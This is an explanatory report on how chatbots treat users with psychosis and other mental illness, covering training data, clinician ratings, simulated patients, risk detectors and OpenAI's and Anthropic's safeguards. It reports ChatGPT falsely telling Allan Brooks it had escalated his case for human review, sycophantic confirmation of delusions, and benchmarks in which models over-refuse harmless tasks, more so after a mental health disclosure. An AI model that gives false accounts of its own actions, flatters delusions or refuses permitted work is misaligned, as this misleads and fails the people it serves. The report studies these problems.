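If *A* rises sharply after preference training, reward is the likely cause. If *A* is already high in the pretrained model and stays there, the pretraining text is the more likely cause. But this test could not distinguish a shortage of text by ill people from harmful associations in the existing text, because both would affect the pretrained model.

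To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect at a time. They could vary the amount of first-person writing by people with psychosis, keep stigmatising passages about the illness or replace them with neutral ones, and use ratings from clinicians, ratings from simulated users who like being agreed with, or no ratings. With two settings for each kind of text and three for the ratings, this makes 12 models. The added first-person writing should not come with ideal replies, because those would also teach the chatbot how to respond.

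The researchers would then measure separately whether each model recognises signs of psychosis, whether it expresses stigma and whether it confirms the delusion. They would need matching messages from healthy people to check that a model had not started treating everyone as ill. If scarcity is the main cause, extra first-person writing should reduce all kinds of inappropriate reply to ill users, whichever ratings the model is then trained on. If reward is the main cause, the extra writing should improve recognition but do little to stop a model trained on user approval from confirming delusions. It might even make that model more dangerous, because a chatbot that is better at recognising deluded users can more easily learn that they reward agreement.

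## Does fine-tuning on expert or patient data repair the behaviour?

If a chatbot has learned from too few good replies to severely ill people, developers can collect more and fine-tune the model on them. Each example usually pairs a message *x* with a reply *y*, and fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce

−log *p*(*y* | *x*),

averaged over all the examples. This makes the model more likely to reply as the writer of *y* did, so the result depends heavily on who wrote the replies. Developers have four main sources of such data.

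| Source | Who writes the replies | What a model can learn | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' own conversations | Other patients, volunteers or counsellors | How people in distress really write | Consent and privacy |
| Therapy transcripts | Therapists | How a session proceeds | Privacy, and the loss of tone and expression |
| Answers written by clinicians | Clinicians or people they supervise | What experts think a good reply looks like | High cost and imaginary patients |
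| Simulated patients | The model itself, with a grader scoring the result | How to conduct a whole conversation | Unrealistic patients and graders |

### How Dartmouth trained Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College tried three kinds of data for the therapy chatbot Therabot. In 2019 they began with conversations from online forums where people with mental health problems support one another, hoping the model would learn to be supportive. Nicholas Jacobson, who co-leads the project, says in the podcast *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* that they used hundreds of thousands of these conversations. When the team told the model they felt depressed and asked what to do, it answered that it didn't want to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report. People who reply on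 such forums are often ill themselves, so a model that imitates them may learn to sound like a depressed person instead of someone helping one.

The team then trained the model on transcripts of educational films of psychotherapy. This version replied "Mm hmm, go on", and by about the fifth message it had usually traced the user's problems to a parent. Real therapists also say little while a patient talks, but they show that they are listening through their expressions, which a transcript doesn't record.

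Finally, the researchers wrote their own data. More than 100 people spent three years on invented scenarios and replies based on evidence about what works in therapy. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a commentary on the trial, says development took over 100,000 hours of work. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, states that research assistants wrote the training conversations, so "expert data" is not necessarily written entirely by psychiatrists.

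The last version was clearly the best, but the versions were not compared in a controlled way. Language models improved greatly after 2019, so a better starting model may explain some of the difference. Accounts of the starting model also conflict. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team trained its own model from scratch, whereas The Mental Elf quotes the trial paper's description of a language model fine-tuned on expert-curated dialogues.

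### What the Therabot trial measured

The trial assigned 106 adults to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among participants with depression who used Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 31% fall in anxiety symptoms, and a 19% fall in concerns about weight and body image among people at risk of eating disorders.

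These percentages include improvement that would have happened anyway. On a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, Therabot users improved by 6.13 points after four weeks, while people on the waiting list improved by 2.63. The 3.5-point difference is the better estimate of Therabot's effect.

Even this difference does not show that the expert-written data mattered. John Torous, a psychiatrist who was not involved, told The Star that ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, might have helped as much. *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms*, Gilbert's paper for the British charity Centre for Mental Health, describes a 2026 study by Kuta and colleagues that did include ChatGPT. Both ChatGPT and a chatbot designed for mental health reduced depressive symptoms compared with a control group, but many participants using the specialised chatbot dropped out.

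Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. Participants who used Therabot sent about 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. The Star reports that staff checked messages before users received them, but The Mental Elf, drawing on the trial paper, reports that staff checked them afterwards and contacted users to correct mistakes, so some users saw bad replies.

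This error rate may not apply to severely ill people, whom the trial excluded. Participants had chosen to join a study of an AI chatbot, and about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. The trial supports using expert-written data for common conditions, under supervision, but it didn't test whether such data improves replies to delusions.

### Who may use patients' conversations?

The trial also produced thousands of messages from real patients. Heinz told Valley News that his team has never trained on them, because this would require every participant's consent. He said removing names would not be enough, since a reader could probably still identify many of the participants.

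Conversations with people in crisis can contain signs that an expert would not think to invent. In a 2015 talk, Nancy Lublin, then head of the counselling service Crisis Text Line, said that a message containing the words "numbs" and "sleeve" was a 99% match for self-harm by cutting. The service's software used such matches to suggest questions to the counsellor. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) quotes the talk in an account of how the service later lost the public's trust over its data.

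*Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (Reierson, 2024) reports that Crisis Text Line's website promised in 2016 never to allow commercial use of its conversations, and that the promise had disappeared by July 2017. In January 2018, the service licensed its transcripts, with identifying details removed, to its for-profit spin-off Loris.ai, which had the same chief executive. Loris.ai used them to develop software for customer service agents, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement in January 2022, three days after Politico revealed it.

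The dispute was about whether users had agreed to the use of their data. They had received a link to terms of service that allowed it, but danah boyd, a former chair of the board, later wrote that she had known nobody would read them. Reierson, a former volunteer, objects that the transcripts also contain volunteers' words, and that some users were children, for whom research rules are stricter. The American privacy group EPIC argues that neither terms of service nor the removal of personal details could make commercial use ethical. Trujillo (2025), replying for Crisis Text Line, writes that the organisation was open about its relationship with Loris.ai, made no financial gain and required the company to return or delete the data.

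Eysenbach, who edits the journal that published this exchange, accepts that a link to terms of service is not necessarily informed consent, but notes that ethics boards often allow research on de-identified data without consent. He thinks the service's main mistake may have been breaking its promise never to share data commercially. That criticism would apply less to a non-profit that used transcripts to improve its own crisis replies. A company that trained a commercial chatbot on them would face much the same objections as Loris.ai, even if the chatbot helped people in crisis.

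Data that a helpline shares may still omit the people most relevant here. The New Daily's *Royals’ mental health helpline exposed user conversations* (2022) describes a similar complaint about Shout, a British text service that had promised never to share individual conversations. Researchers at Imperial College London studied its messages with ethical approval, but excluded "outliers", including some high-risk conversations. Asking for explicit consent would protect users better, but people who fear surveillance may be the least likely to give it. A dataset collected with consent could therefore include few people with paranoid delusions.

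### What OpenAI's retraining achieved

OpenAI avoided some of these problems in its October 2025 update to GPT-5 by drawing on the more than 170 clinicians mentioned earlier rather than on patients' conversations alone. It also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour and used them to train and test the model.

| Conversations about | Automated score, earlier GPT-5 | Automated score, retrained GPT-5 | Fall in failures implied by these scores | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
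|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% | 42% (507 replies) |

The automated scores are the percentage of replies that complied with OpenAI's guides. For psychosis and mania, the share that did not comply fell from 73% to 8%, a much larger improvement than the clinicians saw.

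One reason may be that the automated test compared the new model with the GPT-5 of August 2025, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. If the August model handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o did, the new model would show a larger gain against it. OpenAI also picked test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. If it picked them partly because the August model had failed on them, that would also lower the August model's score.

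The standards also differed. The automated test measured whether replies followed the guides the model was trained on, so the model should do well on it, but clinicians could object to a reply for reasons the guides omit. The two areas with the largest automated gains, psychosis and emotional reliance, had the smallest gains according to clinicians. The model may have learned the guides better than it learned clinical judgement, although the different starting points could also explain this pattern.

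Disagreement between clinicians can also make an improvement look smaller. If they marked half of all replies as undesirable, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so their actual agreement of 71% to 77% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Suppose there is a correct verdict for each reply, and each clinician independently gets it wrong with probability *e*. Two clinicians then agree with probability

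1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*),

which implies that *e* is between about 13% and 18%. If *r* is the true share of bad replies, the clinicians will mark a share of

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*r*

as bad. Let *e* be 15%. If bad replies really fell from 73% to 8%, the clinicians would report a fall from about 66% to 21%, a reduction of 69% instead of 89%. If bad replies started at only 20%, a true reduction of 89% would look like 43%. OpenAI gives the clinicians' result only as a percentage reduction, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from such errors.

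The calculation assumes that each reply has a correct verdict. This may be wrong, because well-informed clinicians disagree about how to respond. One may want a delusion gently questioned where another would leave it alone. In that case, a score of 92% means that the model follows one company's view.

OpenAI also estimates that undesired replies in difficult mental health conversations fell by 65% in actual use. In DelusionEval, a later outside test that replays conversations, GPT-5.4 gave 69% fewer delusional replies than GPT-4o. These results are good evidence that post-training can change how a chatbot responds to delusions. But they don't show how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' written answers, because OpenAI changed the model in other ways between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

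### Practising on simulated patients

A set of written answers cannot cover every turn a conversation might take. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model by having it conduct whole simulated intake interviews. An intake interview is the first meeting in which a clinician collects a patient's history and considers possible diagnoses.

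The researchers, many from Google DeepMind, used one language model to write patient scenarios. The model being trained, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then interviewed a simulated patient, who might withhold important facts until the model had built trust and asked the right question. A grading model scored the transcript for diagnosis, communication and safety. Training compared several conversations and made the model more likely to behave as it had in the better-scoring ones.

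In the main test, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, running each scenario with both the trained and the original model. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. They scored the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 scenarios. A separate test used 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour.

| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
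|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill, out of 5 (psychiatrists as patients) | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Suitable list of possible diagnoses (psychiatrists as patients) | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Underestimated an acute danger (simulated patients) | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| Missed a warning sign (simulated patients) | 10.9% | 6.2% |

Much of the improvement may come from asking more questions. The trained model typically took 60 turns, compared with eight for the original, and the largest gains were in history-taking. A psychiatrist playing a patient will answer 60 questions, but someone in acute psychosis might leave or become more suspicious. The trained model was not significantly better at building a relationship with the patient.

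The model still made serious mistakes. It recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7% of the interviews with psychiatrists, and it omitted at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated intakes. Software that checks replies for harmful text cannot detect such omissions. No real patients took part, and Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that such a system needs outside safeguards and a clinician's supervision before anyone tests it on patients.

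Simulation lets developers include as many rare cases as they like. In *AnchorSIPS*, Oliveira, Fong and colleagues (2026) created 10,000 artificial interviews about psychosis risk because privacy and consent rules make real ones hard to share. About 15% of the simulated patients have psychosis, and another 21% have milder or early symptoms. Some patients are vague or guarded, and others reveal symptoms late.

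For each interview, ordinary software first sets the patient's symptoms, the questions and the correct assessment. A language model then writes only the patient's words. This prevents the patient's illness from changing halfway through, a common fault when a language model writes the whole conversation. Three trained reviewers checked whether the transcripts supported the recorded assessments, but not whether real people with psychosis talk this way.

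Simulated patients can look realistic individually but still make up an unrealistic population. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four inexpensive models to answer a depression questionnaire as people from 120 demographic groups. Among answers that indicated depression, only 2.7% broke a basic diagnostic rule, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. But average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a 24-point scale. The models produced too much moderate depression, and one set of 14,400 answers contained no severe cases.

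The prompts specified demographic groups, not illnesses, so a developer could still ask for severe cases directly. The study also covered depression rather than psychosis. But it gives developers a reason to set the mix of patients themselves, as Oliveira and colleagues did, and to compare that mix with clinical records.

### Patients who are unusual even among patients

Garcia and colleagues argue that fine-tuning shifts the problem to a smaller group without removing it. Training on data from psychiatric patients can help a model serve people who are "typically atypical", those with a familiar pattern of illness. People who are "atypically atypical", with rare combinations of symptoms or unusual circumstances, may still get the wrong reply. If developers collect data from them too, some people will be unusual even within that group, and so on.

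They cite a count of 227 combinations of symptoms that qualify as major depression. A diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms, and at least one of them must be low mood or loss of interest. There are 256 ways to have at least five of the nine symptoms, and 29 of these include neither low mood nor loss of interest, which leaves 227. But many of these combinations call for the same reply, so a chatbot doesn't need 227 kinds.

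Their main example is a patient whose anxiety and paranoia flare up when something disrupts his routine. Heavy snow has closed the only nearby shop, he fears running out of medication, and the partner who usually calms him is stuck at work. He messages a chatbot in near panic. It suggests waiting out the storm or contacting his partner, which only reminds him that he is alone.

This example combines two problems, one of which is a shortage of data on unusual patterns of illness. Collecting more data should help with that. Suppose a chatbot initially serves 560,000 ill people badly, and each round of data collection fixes its replies to 60% of those still badly served. The number falls to 224,000 after one round, about 90,000 after two and 36,000 after three. Every round leaves some people badly served, but fewer than the round before. Each round would also cost more per person helped, because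 the remaining people are harder to find.

The snow, the medication and the stranded partner are facts about one morning that no training set can contain, so a chatbot can learn about them only by asking. Garcia and colleagues agree that questions can help a great deal, but they warn that asking many of them may add to the user's distress. They also concede that he could not have seen a therapist in the storm. A fair test would therefore compare the chatbot with help he could get, such as a telephone crisis line, whose staff also wouldn't know about the snow until he told them.

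Schmidgall and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much the regress matters in practice. The team sorted simulated patients by difficulty and gave each interview an overall score from 0 to 1. Training raised the average from 0.34 to 0.65 for easy patients and from 0.25 to 0.51 for difficult "edge" cases. The difficult patients benefited almost as much, but the gap widened from 0.09 to 0.14. In the speech recordings described earlier, fine-tuning similarly helped the speakers with the highest error rates but left them far behind the rest.

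Neither test measures how a model replies to real patients with delusions. A more direct test would leave particular delusions or combinations of symptoms out of the training data, then compare the model's replies to patients who have them with its replies to patients whose symptoms it was trained on. A small difference would mean that what the model learned carries over to unusual patients.

In a response to OpenAI's retraining, Garcia and colleagues call clinician-written examples and ratings "not enough". They cite the case of Adam Raine, to whom ChatGPT gave dangerous details once he said he was creating a character. This is good evidence that earlier safety training had failed. But the same loophole would work for almost anyone, so we can learn little from it about patients who differ from most other patients, and developers could write training examples to close it. OpenAI has since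 reported that its newer models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide.

Garcia and colleagues write that more data, especially from the least typical patients, can "significantly ameliorate" the problem, and the measured gains are consistent with this. The remaining failures support their claim that fine-tuning alone cannot make a chatbot safe for every patient.

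### Who decides what a good reply is?

Clinicians and researchers set most of the standards in these projects, but people who use mental health services do not always share them. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), Peng, Raman and colleagues held workshops with 10 service users and 16 peer specialists, who support others and have experienced mental illness or addiction themselves. The team worked with a New Jersey organisation that considers housing, money and friendships as well as symptoms.

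Participants complained that a language model's generic answers often lacked local and cultural knowledge. They also worried that it could damage trust between peer specialists and the people they support, or replace the authority of lived experience. For example, a clinician might want a chatbot to encourage the man who fears a cartel to see a psychiatrist. A peer specialist might first ask whether he has somewhere to sleep where he feels safe, and might mention having once felt hunted too, which a chatbot could not honestly say even if it learned to ask the same question.

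The 26 workshop participants all came from one organisation, and they discussed a tool to assist peer specialists, not a chatbot that patients use alone, so the workshops do not establish what most people with psychosis want. However, clinicians and peer specialists may have different aims, which is a reason to doubt that involving more clinicians would settle the question.

Gilbert, a patient advocate who had recently been through three years of severe mental health problems, describes a case where patient and clinician were each right about something. His psychiatrist wanted him to halve his dose of an anxiety medicine. He cut it by about a quarter and still suffered badly. ChatGPT told him that withdrawal symptoms were common even after small reductions, and helped him plan slower ones. Later it encouraged his theory that eye movements caused his anxiety, which doctors and therapists had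 never taken seriously. His therapist told him to stop using ChatGPT, and Gilbert came to agree that the habit was becoming addictive. Evaluating ChatGPT only by his satisfaction at the time would have missed the harm, and evaluating it only against his psychiatrist's plan might have marked the useful withdrawal advice as a mistake.

Developers could ask clinicians and people who have recovered from psychosis to rate replies on different questions. Clinicians are better placed to judge whether a reply confirms a delusion or overlooks a danger. People who have recovered can judge whether it would have felt mocking or threatening while they were ill, and they may be less inclined to reward agreement than someone who is still deluded. They won't represent everyone, because those who never came to see themselves as ill may not volunteer. Developers should keep the two sets of ratings separate,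 because a reply that clinicians approve of may still drive patients away, and an average could hide this.

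## Can a chatbot detect a rare user and adapt safely?

An adaptive safeguard changes a model's replies to one user when signs of risk appear in that user's messages or history, whereas fine-tuning changes its replies to everyone who sends a given message. For the man who wrongly believes that a cartel is after him, the safeguard would work in roughly four steps.

1. Software scans his messages, and perhaps notes from earlier chats, for signs such as a belief that his neighbours are signalling to the gang.
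2. It estimates how likely he is to be ill and how much harm could follow.
3. The system chooses a response. It might use gentler wording, withhold a risky detail, hand the conversation to another model, show a helpline or alert someone he trusts.
4. It returns to normal once the risk has probably passed.

### How often would the alarm be right?

The false alarms that make OpenAI's prevalence estimate uncertain also mean that most people a detector flags may be well. Suppose that 700 of a million users (0.07%, in line with OpenAI's estimate) show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them catches 630. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, that adds 9,993 people. Only about 6% of the people it flags would then show these signs.

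If π is again the share of users who are ill, *s* the share of them the detector finds and *f* the share of others it wrongly flags, a flagged person is ill with probability

*p* = *s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π)).

| Others wrongly flagged | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

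Even if a detector found every ill person, the share of its flags that were correct would rise only from 5.9% to 6.5% if it still wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else.

False alarms also add up if the software checks every message. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of a healthy person's messages, at random. Someone who sends 20 messages a week then has a 2% chance of a false alarm in any one week and about a 65% chance over a year. In practice, the errors would fall mostly on people who write about unusual subjects, such as crime novelists, or people who really do have a stalker.

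A suspicious message raises the odds that its sender is ill. If 6.5% of people who send the cartel message are deluded, as in the earlier example, and the detector has a 1% false alarm rate, about 86% of the senders it flags would be deluded. But the false alarm rate would probably be higher in this group, because the healthy senders have written the same alarming sentence. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of them, only 24% of the senders it flagged would be deluded.

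### Matching the response to the certainty

A detector that is usually wrong can still be useful if the response is mild. Let *B* be the good a response does for a real case and *C* the harm it does to someone flagged by mistake. The response does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

To illustrate with invented ratios, suppose that showing a helpline does a person in crisis 100 times as much good as it does a healthy person harm. It is then worth showing when *p* is above about 1%, so even the detector that is right 6% of the time is accurate enough. If alerting a relative does three times as much good as harm, *p* must exceed 25%, which requires the detector that is right 39% of the time. If a police visit harms a healthy person as much as it helps an ill one, *p* must exceed 50%, and neither detector is accurate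 enough. For some responses the benefit *B* could even be negative, since a police visit might frighten or endanger a man in acute psychosis, and then no detector would be accurate enough.

Claude has a safeguard at the mild end of this scale. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a separate detection system that shows a banner with helplines when a conversation may concern distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Users can dismiss the banner, and ignoring it has no consequences for their account. Anthropic says it would rather offer unneeded help than miss someone who needs it. Its *Protecting the well-being of our users* adds that the detector also flags fictional scenes about suicide. In an outside test, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and persisted when they objected or tried to change the subject.

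Switching models is a stronger response. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company said it was doing this because its reasoning model applied safety guidelines more consistently. A mistaken switch gives the user a slower or more guarded answer than he wanted.

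A false alarm does more harm when another person learns of it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no chat details.

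Human review can make a weak detector usable. Suppose that reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases in the example above and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false alarms. That leaves 567 real cases and about 500 false ones, so 53% of confirmed alerts would be right, compared with 6% before review. But the share of ill people caught would fall from 90% to 81%. Reviewers would also have to check almost 13 million people a week if the detector, with its 1% false alarm rate, were applied to 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI limits the work by covering only self-harm and only people who have set up a contact.

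The most severe response is to refer the user to the police. OpenAI said in 2025 that human reviewers might refer cases involving an imminent threat to other people, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

Models also adapt without a separate detector, though often crudely. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 840 messages they wrote about 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, each at four levels from absent to severe. Their standard was mental health first aid, which teaches people without clinical training to support others and to suggest professional help when symptoms last or disrupt daily life. All eight models suggested professional help far more often once a message mentioned even a mild symptom. As symptoms became more severe, some models adjusted much more than others. Telling a model to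 play a fictional character made it suggest professional help much less often, so a user may lose this protection during role-play, when the chatbot seems most like a companion.

### Detection without a response

Detecting a problem helps only if someone acts on it. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe over nearly a month that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him, which suggests that software could have detected the problem. This does not establish that OpenAI was running those tools on his chats at the time.

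When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it. ChatGPT told him it had escalated the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

### When to return to normal

A safeguard can also end too soon for a user in a psychotic episode, which can last for weeks. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said its switch to another model was temporary and applied to single messages (quoted in Willison, 2025). Claude's banner does not reappear for about two hours after a user sees it.

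OpenAI's figures imply that roughly one in seven messages from a user with possible signs of psychosis or mania shows those signs. An ordinary message is therefore weak evidence of recovery, because about six in seven of that user's messages are ordinary. If healthy users almost always send ordinary messages, each one multiplies the odds of illness by about 6/7. Starting from even odds, it would take about 30 consecutive ordinary messages to bring the probability of illness below 1%. The number could be higher if signs cluster in particular conversations, since a user who changes the subject to recipes may be just as deluded as before.

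### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", notes that ChatGPT carries from one chat to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern, not to personalise ordinary chats. Mental health professionals advised on when to create a note and how long to take it into account. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context, so that it might withhold a detail it would normally give.

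The company tested these changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. It reports how much the rate of safe responses improved, but not the starting rate or whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 60%, for example, is a relative improvement of 50% but an increase of 20 percentage points. The final rate cannot exceed 100%, so each interpretation implies a maximum starting rate.

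| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible starting rate, if relative | Highest possible starting rate, if percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

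The 39% improvement seems more likely to be relative, but that leaves a wide range of possible results. If ChatGPT had responded safely in 40% of the self-harm tests that spanned several conversations, it would now do so in about 56%. If it had started at 70%, it would now do so in about 97%.

OpenAI also had the notes scored in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that about two thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. The difference matters because a false note could make ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous in later conversations.

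In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This makes widespread harm to ordinary users unlikely, but a test of average preference could easily miss a problem that affected one user in a thousand.

The notes so far cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may try the method next in biology and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention psychosis. Extending it to delusions would be harder, because a note that a user "fears a cartel" could accurately record what he wrote without showing whether he is ill or in danger.

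### Does knowing the user make answers safer?

Several research groups have tested what happens when a model, or the person or software judging it, has information about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. Another model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and again for particular users, whose profiles came from people with professional experience in healthcare or finance.

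For highly vulnerable users, who might be poor, isolated and chronically ill at once, the rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), even though the answers were the same. For users with few vulnerabilities, the rating stayed the same or rose slightly. Testing with an average user in mind can therefore miss danger to the people most at risk.

The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to each question, so that the models could adapt. Ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than those that users said they would be most likely to mention, largely because the two lists were nearly the same. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because nobody checked o3's ratings against experts' judgements, and a judge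 that reads "highly vulnerable" may lower its score whatever the answer contains.

Fuller information seems to help more. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues) tested six models on 14,000 scenarios, with and without a profile of up to ten facts about the user, such as age, emotional state and history of self-harm. Profiles raised the average score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, a reported improvement of 43.2%. But one of the three scoring criteria was how well the answer fitted the user's circumstances, and an answer written without the profile could hardly score well on that.

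Wu and colleagues also built software that asks for missing information. It works out in advance which facts are most useful for each kind of question, then asks for them one at a time until it has enough to answer safely. This took 2.7 questions on average and raised scores by up to 31.6%. But the man who fears a cartel could feel interrogated by even three questions about his mental state.

Another benchmark, *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025), gave 18 models a user's profile and a request that is harmless for most people but risky for that user. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of these requests. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of requests that posed no risk to the user. The models are now old, and three were filters for generally harmful content, not assistants.

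The benchmark also counts only a refusal as safe. For example, if a person with depression asks a shopping agent to buy the ingredients for a margarita, the agent must refuse to pass. Many people with depression would find that insulting. A careful answer with some advice would also count as a failure, so a low score is only partly evidence of danger.

More information about a user can even make a model less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that stored details about a user can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate, because it judges the user's intention by the context instead of the request. For instance, if the stored notes show months of ordinary interest in chemistry, a dangerous question could look like part of the user's hobby. A safety note has to point out the danger, and the model has to give that note more weight than the reassuring details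 around it.

### Privacy and the fear of being watched

A detector infers people's health from private conversations, and when an illness is rare, most of the people it flags may not have it. A stored inference could do lasting harm if it leaked or an insurer obtained it. The best argument for accepting some monitoring is that some people confide only in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, and who later died.

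Developers can limit the intrusion by storing little and deleting it soon. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say when it deletes safety summaries or whether users can read or correct them. Developers can also monitor the chatbot instead of the user. Software could flag a reply for confirming the man's belief that his neighbours work for a cartel without assessing whether he is ill. It would still have to read the conversation, but it would not need to attach a diagnosis to his account.

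Safeguards can seem to confirm the fears of people with paranoid delusions. A man who believes that someone is monitoring his messages is partly right if software is scanning them for signs of illness. A sudden change in the chatbot's tone, or a call from a friend whom ChatGPT has alerted, could look to him like part of a plot. OpenAI reported no tests with paranoid users when it announced its safety summaries and Trusted Contact, so how often this happens is unknown.

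Hiding the monitoring would avoid some of this distress but make it worse if he found out. A better approach is to explain the safeguard to every user in advance and have the chatbot answer questions about it truthfully. ChatGPT instead told Brooks that his distress had set off internal alarms, though it had no way to check. For mild concerns, the cautious reply described earlier may be enough, and it requires no visible intervention.

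### Choosing for the user

People who were not in crisis complained that OpenAI's model switching was paternalistic. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* objected to "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". The Decoder reported that users could detect the switch only by asking which model was active, and that its scope had grown from acute distress to any sensitive or emotional topic. The wider scope includes grieving or heartbroken people who may have valued the original model's warmth.

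Some of these objections are more about secrecy than the safeguard itself, and a visible notice would answer them, but letting people decide in advance would answer more. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whose organisation runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026) that participants wanted to choose a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly. People who do this limit their own future choices, rather than having a company limit them.

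But an optional safeguard protects only people who know about it and want it. When NPR's reporters tried ChatGPT in September 2026, it did not mention Trusted Contact to a new user, and its first replies were that it had no such feature. The feature was also unavailable in voice conversations. OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving numbers. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to name anyone. A man who suspects his family of working for the cartel would be even less likely to name a contact.

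### Worse service after a disclosure

Telling a chatbot about a mental health condition can make it less useful for unrelated tasks. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested models that can use software tools on harmless tasks. Some prompts began with a short biography that mentioned an office job and a liking for films. Others added "I have a mental health condition" to the end of the same biography.

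| Model | Refused, no biography | Refused, biography only | Refused, biography and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

More than half of the increase for Opus and Haiku came from the biography alone. The disclosure's separate effect was modest and often not statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for multiple comparisons. The tasks were also harmless versions of malicious ones, which may have made the models more suspicious than they would be in everyday use. Yildirim does not attribute the effect to stigma, because the models may have treated the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and become more cautious.

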